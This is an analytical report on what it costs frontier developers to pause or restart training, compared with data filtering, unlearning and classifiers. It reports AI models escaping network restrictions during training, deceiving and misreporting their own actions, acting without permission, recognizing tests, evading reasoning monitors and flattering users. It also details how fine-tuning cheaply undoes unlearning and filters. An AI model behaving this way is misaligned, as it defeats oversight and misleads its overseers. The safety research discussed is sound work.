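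OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run for longer. The run was still on hold on 18 August and went ahead on 28 August, after the company had put new security requirements in place. The hold lasted at least ten days, but OpenAI did not say when it began. The company wrote that it had "restarted" the run, but the run was post-training for future versions of Astra, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that it went back to pretraining.

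The second pause came in September, when an agent got through a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions during training and used a public chatbot. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reported that OpenAI stopped that training run and temporarily halted similar work with its most capable models. In mid-November, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported that training had only recently resumed, with the models cut off from the internet. It calls the pause brief, although a pause from late September until shortly before the article would have lasted several weeks.

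Both pauses happened because of what the models did and because the barriers around them were weak. Filtering out hazardous text would not have closed the gap in the network. The pauses still show what it costs a leading developer to stop for a few weeks.

OpenAI has given no total, but it wrote on 18 August that the new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". The only dollar figure available is for something much smaller, the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Experts consulted by Fortune for *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) thought OpenAI had probably spent $4 million to $15 million on compute for that investigation.

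This rough estimate of the cost of the two-week pause uses the same assumptions as the estimate for Astra's final run. If the pause left 100,000 Blackwell GPUs idle at $2.80 an hour, it would have wasted 33.6 million GPU-hours, worth $94 million. That is about 16 percent of the $0.6 billion it would cost to repeat the final run.

The true waste was probably lower, because OpenAI continued smaller-scale training and work on customer products, and could have moved some of the idle chips to those. But the $94 million excludes the engineers' time and any revenue lost because later models were delayed.

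Some of the cost continued after the pauses ended. For models at least as capable as Sol, OpenAI now monitors all reinforcement learning and testing that involves tools. Small detectors check the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators. OpenAI estimates that this adds roughly 20 percent to the inference compute being monitored (the compute that models use to produce text and actions). At that rate, a developer that spends $3 billion on monitored inference would spend another $0.6 billion on monitoring, as much as the assumed cost of repeating Astra's final run.

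A filter could not save all of that money. The monitoring is there to catch unauthorized actions, such as stealing data or disabling safeguards, and a model that knew nothing about pathogens could still take them. A filter might allow lighter monitoring if it made a model much worse at hacking, but filtering is likely to work least well in that field.

### The model that OpenAI dropped

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in October 2026, but on 28 September the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the company had scrapped the release. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, told the newspaper that the model fell short in alignment tests, which assess whether a system does what people intend, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. The model was more deceptive than its predecessor and at times gave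 false accounts of what it had or had not done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools when doing so could be unsafe.

The new version was less likely to stop before finishing a task. According to Digital Trends, Jain said it was difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles. Training that rewards a model for finishing tasks could plausibly have caused both this improvement and the fault, but OpenAI said only that it would investigate.

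OpenAI apparently kept most of what it had trained. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that the company would keep the "base architecture" and run more reinforcement learning for future versions of GPT-6. Strictly, an architecture is a model's design, without any trained weights. But more reinforcement learning requires a trained model, and Digital Trends writes that OpenAI would continue refining the underlying model, so OpenAI probably kept the base model's weights. Both articles retell the *Journal*'s report, so they are not independent evidence.

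If GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra share a base model, the new faults in GPT-6.1 Astra must have come from the later training, because GPT-6 Astra was more honest and stayed within its permitted scope more reliably. OpenAI therefore had little reason to consider repeating the pretraining, which would have cost hundreds of millions of dollars without addressing the cause. Hazardous knowledge, by contrast, comes mostly from pretraining, so OpenAI's decision to keep the base model is weak evidence of what it would do if the base model were the problem.

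The short time between the two versions supports the idea that they share a base. OpenAI was ready to abandon GPT-6.1 Astra 25 days after GPT-6 Astra went on sale, while pretraining a frontier model typically takes about three months. The LessWrong post *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, which is outside commentary and not a company source, says version 6.1 "can be trained largely within a week". If that is right, and OpenAI used 100,000 GPUs for that week at $2.80 per GPU-hour, the training cost about $47 million.

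| Use of compute | Basis of the estimate | Cost | Share of repeating Astra's final run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigating the Hugging Face attack | Experts consulted by Fortune | $4–15 million | 1–2% |
| Training GPT-6.1 Astra | One week on 100,000 GPUs, as a commentator's remark implies | $47 million | 8% |
| Two-week pause | 100,000 GPUs idle throughout | $94 million | 16% |
| Repeating Astra's final run | 90 days on 100,000 GPUs | $0.6 billion | 100% |

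Only the first row is based on an outside estimate of what OpenAI spent. The others use assumed values for the number of chips, their price and, except for the two-week pause, the length of the run. The amount wasted on GPT-6.1 Astra could be several times higher if its reinforcement learning took longer, or lower if OpenAI reused part of that training in the next version.

### The replacement

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 50 days after the news that it had dropped version 6.1. The dropped model was due in October, so customers got their update 17 to 47 days late. At the recent pace of 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the frontier rises by 0.7 to 1.8 points in that time, less than half its four-month gain.

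The 50 days are only a rough measure of how long the repair took. OpenAI has not said whether it built GPT-6.2 Astra from the weights of version 6.1 or from an earlier checkpoint, and it may have started on the new version before it dropped the old one. The second training pause also took up part of the period. Even so, OpenAI went from a model it would not release to one it was willing to release in less than two months, compared with a middle estimate of six months for a restart.

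The repair was incomplete. According to the system card, quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. OpenAI had dropped version 6.1 partly because of a similar fault: it sometimes misreported its own actions. OpenAI told users about the problem in the new models and released them anyway. Infobae reports in *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) that the company was still investigating the cause.

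The test results may also make the new model look better aligned than it is. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing tests than GPT-6 Astra did, and that in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. A model that behaves well only when it recognizes a test would score well without being safer in use. OpenAI's results don't show that this happened, but they make equal scores less reassuring.

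In early tests, the new models were also easier to trick into breaking their rules than GPT-6 Astra, so OpenAI made them refuse more high-risk requests. Infobae reports that this has made them less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for permitted cybersecurity work.

Repairing a model later can make it less useful to customers, a loss that does not appear in any compute bill. GPT-6.2 Astra is better at hacking than GPT-6 Astra. In an internal test using recent flaws in V8 and Chrome, it ran its own code in 53.5 percent of attempts, compared with 31.5 percent for GPT-6 Astra. Yet most customers get less help with security from GPT-6.2 Astra, because OpenAI cannot reliably tell defenders from attackers and has to refuse some of both.

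A filter would not have avoided that loss, because a model that had never learned how attacks work could help neither attackers nor defenders. With refusals and classifiers, OpenAI can still give approved users the full ability, and it planned to offer reduced refusals to a small group of them at launch. A developer with a filtered model would need to train a second, unfiltered one to serve those users.

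It is hard to tell how much the dropped release hurt OpenAI in the market. Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 5.5 on the day the news came out, and Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November, eight days before GPT-6.2 Astra. Thezvi reports that Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are about level on Epoch AI's index, where Anthropic had previously trailed. OpenAI therefore lost its lead on that index in the weeks when it had no new Astra to sell. But Anthropic's progress alone could explain this, and a version 6.1 released in October might have fared no better against Fable 5.2.

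OpenAI also kept selling GPT-6 Astra throughout. It seems to have sold a GPT-6.1 version of Sol, its lighter model, too, because Infobae compares the new Sol's prices with that version's. Dropping one model left a gap at the top of the range, but customers could still buy OpenAI's other models. A developer that found hazardous knowledge in a base model would be worse off if several of its products shared that base, since it might have to restrict all of them at once.

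### Going back to the previous version

A developer that has released a faulty update can sometimes just withdraw it. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then its flagship model, and the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company restored the previous version three days later, according to FXStreet's *OpenAI ignored experts when it released overly agreeable ChatGPT* (2025). This probably took very little compute, because the old weights were still available and customers had been using them the week before.

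Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers noticed that the model's behavior seemed slightly off. The company released it anyway because users who had tried it liked it, and later called this the wrong decision. The testers had only an impression, which the company weighed against measured approval from users. A developer with uncertain evidence that a model has hazardous knowledge would face a similar choice between acting on a vague danger and releasing a finished model that customers want.

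Going back to the previous version would remove hazardous knowledge only if that version lacked it. This might be true when a new, larger base model crosses a threshold for the first time. The developer would then also lose the new model's unrelated abilities until it had a safer model. If the two versions share a base model, the old one probably contains the same knowledge, and going back would remove only the skill in using it that later training had added.

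To withdraw a model, a developer must also still control its weights. OpenAI could replace GPT-4o for everyone because the model ran on computers it controlled. A company that has published a model's weights cannot take them back, so its last chance to remove hazardous knowledge is before release.

### Has anyone restarted to remove hazardous knowledge?

No frontier developer appears to have publicly reported restarting a pretraining run for this purpose. OpenAI says it responded to the Critical threshold with safeguards for the trained model, for both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra.

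The lack of reported restarts is weak evidence that none has happened. The public heard about GPT-6.1 Astra because OpenAI's safety chief spoke to a newspaper about it. A base model abandoned halfway through pretraining might never have had a public name or launch date, and the developer could present its replacement as the next model. Companies also choose which safety decisions to describe. A developer that had spent hundreds of millions of dollars removing dangerous knowledge might want credit for it, but would have to admit that it had trained on the material.

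OpenAI changes its pretraining data for safety reasons when it trains a new model. Its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* lists the composition of the pretraining data among the improvements that made Astra better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. *Path to Astra* mentions "pre-training interventions" without describing them. Both passages concern the model's behavior rather than the removal of hazardous knowledge, and Astra still reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. OpenAI made these changes in a training run it was going to do anyway, not in a restart.

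## Experiments on filtering before training and repair afterwards

OpenAI's repairs to Astra probably left most of the model's knowledge of hacking in its weights. Researchers have tried to keep unwanted knowledge out of models from the start, or remove it afterwards, in experiments on models that needed thousands of times less compute than Astra. These experiments provide rough estimates of what the alternatives to a restart would cost, and measurements of how much further training undoes them.

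### What it costs to filter a corpus

The cost of filtering grows with the amount of text, not the size of the model. O'Brien and colleagues used 2,880 GPU-hours to filter about 550 billion tokens. At that rate, filtering 30 trillion tokens would take about 157,000 GPU-hours, or roughly $0.3 million at $2 per GPU-hour. Repeating Astra's final training run would cost about 1,900 times as much.

The FLOP counts point the same way. Running the filter took about 1.4 × 10⁸ FLOP per token, averaged over the whole corpus. Training a model with N parameters takes about 6N FLOP per token, so the filter's share of the training compute is

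1.4 × 10⁸ ÷ 6N

This comes to 0.3 percent for a model with 6.9 billion parameters and 0.02 percent for one with 100 billion. O'Brien and colleagues give a higher figure, 0.83 percent, because they include building the filter. About 70 percent of the filter's FLOP went into one-off work, in which larger language models labeled documents and wrote training examples for the classifier. A developer with a bigger corpus would not need much more of this work.

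Those figures describe the two-stage version of the filter. The strong filter, which removed 8 to 9 percent of documents, uses only the first stage, the keyword list. It needs no GPUs, but it removes more harmless text. On a test set, the list flagged 98 percent of the hazardous documents, but only 44 percent of the documents it flagged were hazardous.

A more accurate classifier can cost much more to run. Chen and colleagues compared six methods on test documents written by a language model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given written instructions on what counts as hazardous, did best with an F1 score of 0.96 (a score of 1 means no missed hazards and no false alarms). A much smaller fine-tuned model scored 0.94. Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so the team used the small model.

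Running a model takes about two FLOP per parameter per token, while training it takes about six. A classifier as large as the model being trained would therefore add a third to pretraining compute, and one with a tenth of the parameters would add about 3 percent. If a keyword filter sent only 8.4 percent of documents on to the classifier, as in the pretraining corpus of O'Brien and colleagues, even the full-size classifier would add less than 3 percent.

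The extra expense might not produce a better filter, though. When Chen and colleagues added Sonnet as a second check after the small model, the language model trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on the hazard test than one trained with no filtering. They suspect that real web pages differ too much from the artificial documents Sonnet had done well on.

### How much knowledge a filter removes

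Chen and colleagues tested their filtered and unfiltered models with multiple-choice questions on weapons-related knowledge. Filtering lowered the score from 33.7 percent to 30.8 percent. Guessing would score 25 percent, so the margin over guessing fell from 8.7 points to 5.8, which they call a one-third reduction. But the unfiltered model's score was already low, so the result is weak evidence about how filtering would affect a model that has crossed a hazard threshold.

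O'Brien and colleagues got a larger effect. Averaged over two biology tests, their unfiltered model scored 39.7 percent and the strongly filtered one 29.9 percent, so filtering cut the margin over random guessing by two thirds. On the harder test, where the model judges each answer without seeing the others, the filtered model did no better than chance.

Filtering whole documents is crude, since an otherwise harmless article can contain one hazardous paragraph. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge and trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. The most effective version replaced each medical token with a placeholder and did not train the model to predict the original. The classifier does not need to be large. One built from two models with 122 million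 parameters in total had an F1 score of 0.88, compared with 0.81 for a general-purpose classifier with 395 million.

The largest token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute, which is a 7,000-fold slowdown. Removing whole documents instead gave a slowdown of about 30-fold.

Grok 4 used about 24 times as much compute as GPT-4. With a 30-fold slowdown, a filtered model on Grok 4's scale would therefore perform slightly worse on the removed subject than an unfiltered model on GPT-4's scale. With a 7,000-fold slowdown, it would perform about as well on that subject as an unfiltered model trained with 7 × 10²² FLOP, roughly twice what O'Brien and colleagues used for one of their small models. These comparisons assume that a slowdown measured on small models and medical text applies to frontier models.

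The slowdown grew with model size in the experiments, so it might be larger in a frontier model. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) found a similar trend in models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. They removed viral proteins from the training data and compared models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters. As model size increased, the filtered models improved only 36 percent as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but 99 percent as much for other proteins.

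Neither trend extends to models that can reason at length or carry out research. O'Brien and colleagues trained the largest language models in these experiments, using about 3 × 10²² FLOP for each by their own count. Grok 4 took 16,000 times as much. A frontier model might work out some of what a filter had removed, and experiments on small models could not show this.

### What the rest of the model loses

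The filters did little harm to general ability. In the experiment by O'Brien and colleagues, the strongly filtered model averaged 55.5 percent on four standard tests and the unfiltered model averaged 56.1 percent. The model trained with the two-stage filter throughout averaged 57.4 percent, a difference that probably reflects ordinary variation between runs. Filtering is more likely to harm performance in subjects close to the hazard. Chen and colleagues found that an overly aggressive filter mainly reduced performance in harmless chemistry and biology, and token filtering slightly reduced biology scores in the experiment by Rathi and Radford. A developer with customers in drug research would notice these losses more than the averages suggest.

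Filtering can also make it harder to teach a model when to refuse. After Rathi and Radford trained their models to decline medical questions, the document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. But the model with medical tokens removed refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. A developer that retrains a model on filtered data may therefore need to change its refusal training.

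*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) gives a more general reason for caution about discarding text. It tested five common filters meant to improve the quality of web text, which kept between 2 and 50 percent of a sample from Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages. Small models did better with most of the filters, but after enough passes over the same text, models with at least 330 million parameters did best with no filter.

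Mohri and colleagues predict that, for a full collection of 240 trillion tokens, the unfiltered text could become the better choice at around 10³⁰ FLOP, 2,000 times the compute used to train Grok 4. If compute keeps growing fivefold a year, the largest runs will reach that level in 2030.

A hazard filter removes far less text than these quality filters, so their result doesn't directly apply to it. But the text it removes includes many scientific papers, which are probably more useful for training than the average web page. Losing 8 percent of its documents might hurt a developer that is running out of new text more than the small experiments suggest. A developer can replace the lost documents, as Chen and colleagues did, only while it has a larger pool to draw on.

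Mohri and colleagues also found that their larger models learned something useful from documents whose words were in random order. Large models might therefore learn from the hazardous fragments that a filter misses. Rathi and Radford are more optimistic. They found that even an inaccurate classifier could filter effectively if they set it to remove more text and trained the model with enough compute.

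### Unlearning after training

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) is one of the most widely tested unlearning methods. It works on the model's activations, the numbers its internal layers compute as they process text.

The developer fine-tunes the model on hazardous and harmless text together. For hazardous text, training pushes the activations toward a random vector, so that later layers receive something close to noise. For harmless text, it keeps the activations near those of the original model. The quantity that training reduces is

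‖h(hazardous) − c·u‖² + α × ‖h(harmless) − h₀(harmless)‖²

where h stands for the activations of the model being changed, h₀ for those of the original model and u for a fixed random direction. The number c sets how far to push, and α sets how much weight to give to preserving everything else.

RMU needs very little compute. Suppose a developer uses 300 million tokens of hazardous text and 300 million tokens of harmless text. Training takes 12 FLOP per parameter for each pair of one hazardous and one harmless token, and running the original model on the harmless token adds 2. The total is about 0.002 percent of the compute needed to pretrain the model on 30 trillion tokens, or $14,000 if pretraining cost $600 million. The developer would probably spend far more on choosing the text and testing the result.

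Unlearning can look more thorough than filtering until someone tries to restore the removed knowledge. Rathi and Radford's RMU models were initially substantially worse at predicting medical text than their filtered models, but fine-tuning on medical text quickly erased the difference. At 1.8 billion parameters, restoring the token-filtered model took 13 times as many tokens as restoring the RMU model, but restoring the document-filtered model took only 1.5 times as many. The advantage of filtering over RMU therefore depends heavily on the kind of filter.

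O'Brien and colleagues found a wider gap with circuit breaking, a related method that disrupts the activations produced by hazardous text. Their filtered models resisted fine-tuning on up to about 300 million tokens of biology papers, more than ten times what earlier safeguards of this type could withstand. Circuit breaking also failed after fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text, but the filtered models were unaffected. A customer could therefore undo circuit breaking by accident while adapting a model for a harmless purpose.

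O'Brien and colleagues found that a model trained on filtered data and then given circuit breaking resisted several kinds of attack better than a model with only one of the two.

### Preparing for removal during pretraining

Besides removing documents, a developer can change the pretraining procedure. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) trained models on a corpus from which medical text had been filtered. After every 50 ordinary training steps, it used some of the removed text for one step that made the model worse at predicting medical documents. If all steps are the same size, this adds about 2 percent to the compute.

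At 1 billion parameters, it took 2.09 million tokens of medical text to bring this model back to the level of an unfiltered one. The model with filtering alone needed 0.10 million, and a third model, with RMU applied after filtering, needed 0.15 million. The third result shows what unlearning adds to a filter, but it doesn't test later repair, because a developer that skipped the filter would be applying RMU to a model trained on all the medical text.

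Even 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01 percent of the model's pretraining data. When Glarou and Jaggi fine-tuned the model for longer, its scores on medical questions ended up about the same as a token-filtered model's.

Another approach lets the model learn the hazardous material but confines it to weights that the developer can delete. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, reserved a small part of each layer for this purpose. When the model trained on text labeled as hazardous, only the reserved weights changed. When it trained on text labeled as safe, they switched the reserved weights off, so that the model learned to work without them. Unlabeled text could change all the weights. At the end of training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

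The method's main advantage is that it tolerates labeling mistakes, whereas with ordinary filtering the model learns in full from any document the filter misses. In a test with English and Spanish stories, where Spanish was the knowledge to remove, a fifth of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, was left unlabeled. After deletion, the model performed about as well in Spanish as an ordinary model whose training data included fewer than a million Spanish tokens.

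Training this way needs 5 or 6 percent more compute to reach the same general ability, but one run produces both a complete model and one without the hazardous knowledge. A developer that had used this method from the start would not need to restart training after finding a danger in the marked subject. It could delete the reserved weights and keep the complete model for approved users. But Shilov and colleagues tested models of at most 254 million parameters, and the developer has to choose the subject before training begins.

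The table gives the number of fine-tuning tokens involved in undoing each measure.

| Experiment | Largest model | Filtering | Later unlearning | Other change to pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion parameters | resisted up to 305 million | less than a tenth as many | not tested |
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | 85–92 million | 13 million | 92 million, removable weights |
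| Glarou and Jaggi | 1 billion | 0.10 million | 0.15 million, on a filtered model | 2.09 million, suppression steps |

The numbers are comparable only within a row. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a model could answer questions about dual-use biology, while the other two teams tested how well it predicted text. Shilov and colleagues also mixed harmless text into the fine-tuning but left it out of their count.

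### Distillation

Unlearning leaves traces of the old knowledge in the weights, which is probably why fine-tuning restores it so fast. Training a new model to imitate the unlearned model, a method called distillation, avoids this because the new model starts from random weights and copies only the behavior the unlearned model still shows. Rathi and Radford cite work by Lee and colleagues in which a model distilled this way matched one trained only on harmless data. According to O'Brien and colleagues, the largest models in those experiments had 500 million parameters.

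Distillation takes about as much compute as restarting pretraining. Training the new model takes six FLOP per parameter for each token, and running the old, unlearned model takes two more to produce the outputs that the new one imitates. If both are the same size, distillation on the full corpus takes a third more compute than ordinary pretraining. A developer would save money only if learning from a good teacher let the new model train on much less text. A developer without a reliable filter might still choose distillation, because it depends on the unlearned model's behavior instead of on labels for the whole corpus.

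The table gives approximate costs for a model whose final run cost $0.6 billion, assuming all of that was spent on pretraining with 30 trillion tokens.

| Measure | When | Extra compute | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list and small classifier | before pretraining | 0.05% | $0.3 million |
| Classifier with a tenth of the model's parameters | before pretraining | 3.3% | $20 million |
| Suppression steps | during pretraining | 2% | $12 million |
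| Removable weights | during pretraining | 5–6% | $30–36 million |
| Unlearning by RMU | after training | 0.002% | $14,000 |
| Distillation on the full corpus | after training | 133% | $0.8 billion |
| Restart on filtered data | after training | 100% | $0.6 billion |

### Classifiers on inputs and outputs

A classifier that screens prompts and answers uses compute for as long as the model is on sale. Reading a token and generating one both take about two FLOP per parameter, so a classifier with 1 percent of the model's parameters adds about 1 percent to the cost of serving customers. Anthropic spent $2.38 billion on serving paying customers in half a year, so each percentage point would cost about $24 million for those six months.

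The 20 percent added by OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents is a high estimate for customer traffic, because that system does more than screen for hazardous topics. At that rate, the classifiers would cost as much as a $0.6 billion restart in less than eight months, while at 1 percent they would take more than 12 years to reach that amount.

After a restart, the developer could at most drop the classifiers for the subject it had filtered.

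Classifiers also miss things. Rathi and Radford point out that people have found easy ways around the ones frontier developers use. A developer can retrain the classifier, which is far quicker than retraining the model, but only after somebody has noticed the problem.

### Open weights and models behind an API

Durability matters most when a developer publishes the weights, because anyone who downloads the model can fine-tune it and leave out any classifier that came with it. When a developer offers a model only through an API, users send requests to the developer's computers and never handle the weights. The developer can refuse to fine-tune the model on hazardous text and can replace a safeguard that stops working. In that case, unlearning that an hour of fine-tuning would undo may be good enough, as long as nobody steals the weights.

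For open models, the compute needed to undo a filter is cheap. Maiwald and colleagues restored the performance of their largest protein model for $47 to $79, using one H100 for 12 to 20 hours. By the six-FLOP rule, that was less than 0.5% of the pretraining compute. They also estimate that the largest fine-tuning attack in the experiments of O'Brien and colleagues would cost about $50 today. They treat that amount as enough to reverse the filter, whereas O'Brien and colleagues report that their models resisted the attack, but the price of compute would not stop many people in either case.

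Suitable data may be a bigger obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues note that the dataset and tests they used cost more than $200,000 to make and cover only fairly harmless material. Someone trying to restore dangerous knowledge would need to find the right documents and recognize them. This would be much harder for the people with basic technical training in Anthropic's CB-1 threshold than for the well-funded team in CB-2, which could also read the documents without a model's help.

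Filtering can still be useful for a model behind an API, because users cannot extract knowledge that the model never learned. Someone who stole the weights would not get that knowledge either.

But users can supply the knowledge themselves. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions and gave each to their models with the abstract of a paper containing the answer. The filtered models did well. Circuit breaking made it harder for the models to use the abstracts, but no combination of safeguards held up when the models were fine-tuned first. A filtered model with a search tool might therefore find and use much of what the filter removed, if it is public.

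O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a developer could give approved researchers access to a database of restricted documents. The same filtered model could then serve everyone. This probably works less well than a model that learned the subject in pretraining, because looking up a fact is easier than acquiring years of background from a few abstracts.

### Hazards that filtering reaches poorly

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works on precise knowledge that appears in only a few documents, but works less well on general tendencies, such as a willingness to produce abuse or to go along with a harmful request. They cite two studies in which models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to trick than unfiltered ones. They reason that a model needs no special facts to be abusive, and that it may need to have seen abuse to recognize it. The faults that led OpenAI to drop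 GPT-6.1 Astra, deceptive reports and unauthorized actions, are also general tendencies.

Hacking seems to fall in between, since it draws on both reports of particular flaws and general skill with code. None of these filtering experiments tested whether a filter could weaken a model's hacking ability without making it a worse programmer, because they all targeted biology, medicine, weapons-related science or a language. O'Brien and colleagues even used documents on offensive cybersecurity as examples of text that their classifier should keep.

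Unlearning has the same difficulty. In *ConceptGuard*, Kale and Harris (2026) built a test from 2,583 pairs of harmful and harmless uses of the same concept, with cybersecurity the most common topic. They trained models on both uses and then tried to remove only the harmful one. All four methods, including RMU, reduced harmful answers, but with some loss of useful ones.

The simplest unlearning method, which trains the model away from the harmful answers, can also greatly reduce its ability to give useful ones. In a model of 3 billion parameters, it reduced similarity to the harmful reference answers from 0.68 to 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1, and similarity to the useful answers from 0.70 to 0.09. The model had scored 0.18 on the useful answers before any of this training, so unlearning left it worse at them than when it started. Kale and Harris add that filtering such a concept out of the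 training data would remove its harmless uses too.

Some knowledge survives even a complete filter, because a model can infer it from related material. Maiwald and colleagues removed every viral protein from their data, but most of the damage to the model's performance was limited to a single family of viruses. For two other families, the filtered model predicted the effects of mutations almost as well as the unfiltered one.

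## Why a costly restart may not lead developers to filter first

Filtering a frontier model's corpus costs a tiny fraction of what a restart would, but avoiding the cost of a restart is a reason to filter first only if the developer might actually restart. A developer that would respond to hazardous knowledge by repairing the model never expects to pay for a restart, so the price of one gives it no reason to filter.

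### The choice before training and after a crossing

The developer makes two decisions. The first comes before training, when it can filter the corpus at a cost F. If it doesn't filter, the finished model crosses a hazard threshold with probability p. Filtering would have prevented a share q of those crossings.

After a crossing, the developer can restart at a cost R, which here includes the profit lost through delay as well as the chips. Or it can repair the model at a cost P, in which case some risk of harm remains. Let H be the expected value of that harm in dollars, and s the share of it that falls on the developer through lawsuits, fines or lost customers. A developer that cares only about profit picks the cheaper course, so a crossing costs it

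C = the smaller of R and P + s × H

Without filtering, its expected cost is p × C. With filtering, it is F + p × (1 − q) × C, because some filtered models cross the threshold anyway. Filtering therefore pays if

F < p × q × C

If a developer must restart after a crossing, C equals R, and an expensive restart is a strong reason to filter first. If it may repair the model instead, and repair is cheaper, doubling the price of a restart would not change its decision. A developer that bears none of the remaining harm would then compare F with p × q × P. R caps what a crossing can cost the developer, but the cap matters only when repair, including the developer's share of the harm, would cost more than a restart.

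### An example with invented figures

Suppose filtering costs $20 million, the chance of a crossing is 20 percent, and filtering would prevent half of all crossings. Suppose also that a restart costs $5 billion, a repair costs $50 million, and for now the developer bears none of the remaining harm. These figures are invented to illustrate the comparison.

| Rule after a crossing | Expected cost without filtering | Expected cost with filtering | Cheaper choice |
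|---|---|---|---|
| The developer must restart | $1 billion | $520 million | filter |
| The developer may repair | $10 million | $25 million | don't filter |

Filtering costs $20 million. It saves an expected $500 million if the developer must restart training, but only $5 million if the developer may repair the model instead. Filtering then costs more than it saves, and even a filter that prevented every crossing would save only $10 million.

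The invented $5 billion is somewhat more than the earlier estimates imply. Their low end is about $1.8 billion for chips and lost profit if the developer withholds the model. Even at that figure, a compulsory restart would make filtering worth $180 million, nine times its cost. With these values of F, p and q, filtering pays whenever a crossing costs the developer more than $200 million.

### Lost abilities and the wrong hazard

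Filtering can make a model worse at harmless work, and that loss should be counted in F. Experiments on small models found little harm to general ability but some in subjects close to the hazard. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports no loss on unrelated tasks, but this would do little to reassure a developer whose customers work in biology, because the model could still get worse at their tasks.

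Repair also reduces sales, because classifiers and refusals block some legitimate requests. But a developer that waits takes a loss only if the model crosses the threshold, whereas one that filters takes a loss either way. Suppose either measure would reduce profit by $100 million, so that filtering costs $120 million in total and repair costs $150 million. Since filtering avoids the repair only one time in ten, the developer would give up $120 million to save an expected $15 million.

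A developer also has to guess which hazard will appear. If four are equally likely and the filter covers one, q falls from 50 percent to 12.5 percent. Filtering would still save $125 million if a restart were required, but only $1.25 million if the developer could repair the model instead. Covering all four hazards might cost $80 million. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* says that researchers have not yet established which training content leads to which capabilities, so a developer that guesses the hazard correctly might still build a poor filter.

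Developers who wait don't have to guess which abilities need attention, because they can test the finished model. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) summarizes the general result about investment under uncertainty: the more a mistake would cost, the more it is worth waiting before an irreversible decision. This favors waiting here only if repairing the model later works about as well as filtering its data.

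### Harm to other people

The calculation so far assumes that the developer bears none of the harm that remains after a repair. Suppose the repaired model has a 1 percent chance of contributing to a catastrophe that costs $1 trillion, so that H is $10 billion. If the developer bears 1 percent of H, or $100 million, a crossing costs it $150 million in total. Filtering then saves the developer $15 million, which is still less than the $20 million it spends on filtering. The same filter saves society as a whole about $1 billion.

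The developer would start to filter once it bore 1.5 percent of the harm, but it would choose a restart over a repair only if it bore about half. Making developers responsible for a small part of the harm could therefore persuade them to filter without changing what they do after a crossing.

A restart would be better for society in this example, since its $5 billion cost is less than the $10 billion of expected harm. The true gap is probably wider, because much of the revenue a late developer loses goes to its competitors and so isn't a loss to society as a whole.

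Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, write that the market, liability law and regulation push companies to make safe products, but they doubt that any of the three is strong enough for AI. Customers cannot easily judge how safe a complex model is, and many of the people it could harm are not customers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace.

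A company's ability to pay also limits its liability, and Askell and colleagues suggest this would lead companies to give too little weight to the worst outcomes. If a developer could pay at most $150 billion toward the $1 trillion catastrophe, its expected liability would be $1.5 billion even if courts always held it responsible. That would be ample reason to spend $20 million on a filter, and even a 10 percent chance of being held responsible would be enough. But it could be difficult to prove that a model contributed to the catastrophe. Someone who makes a weapon after months of work may have used several models as well as textbooks and colleagues, and a court would have to decide how much one model's answers contributed.

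### Weights that the developer cannot recall

A repair is worth much less to a developer that publishes its weights, because other people can cheaply undo it. After a crossing, such a developer must restart, keep the model closed, or publish it and accept a larger H.

Publishing the weights could raise the expected harm, H, from $10 billion to $50 billion, yet this might not give the developer a stronger incentive to filter. The harm could also become harder to trace to the original developer, since other people will have modified the model. If the developer's share of the harm fell from 1 percent to 0.2 percent, its expected loss would stay at $100 million and it still would not filter, even though the benefit of filtering to everyone else would be about five times as large.

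### Filtering may pay because it is cheap

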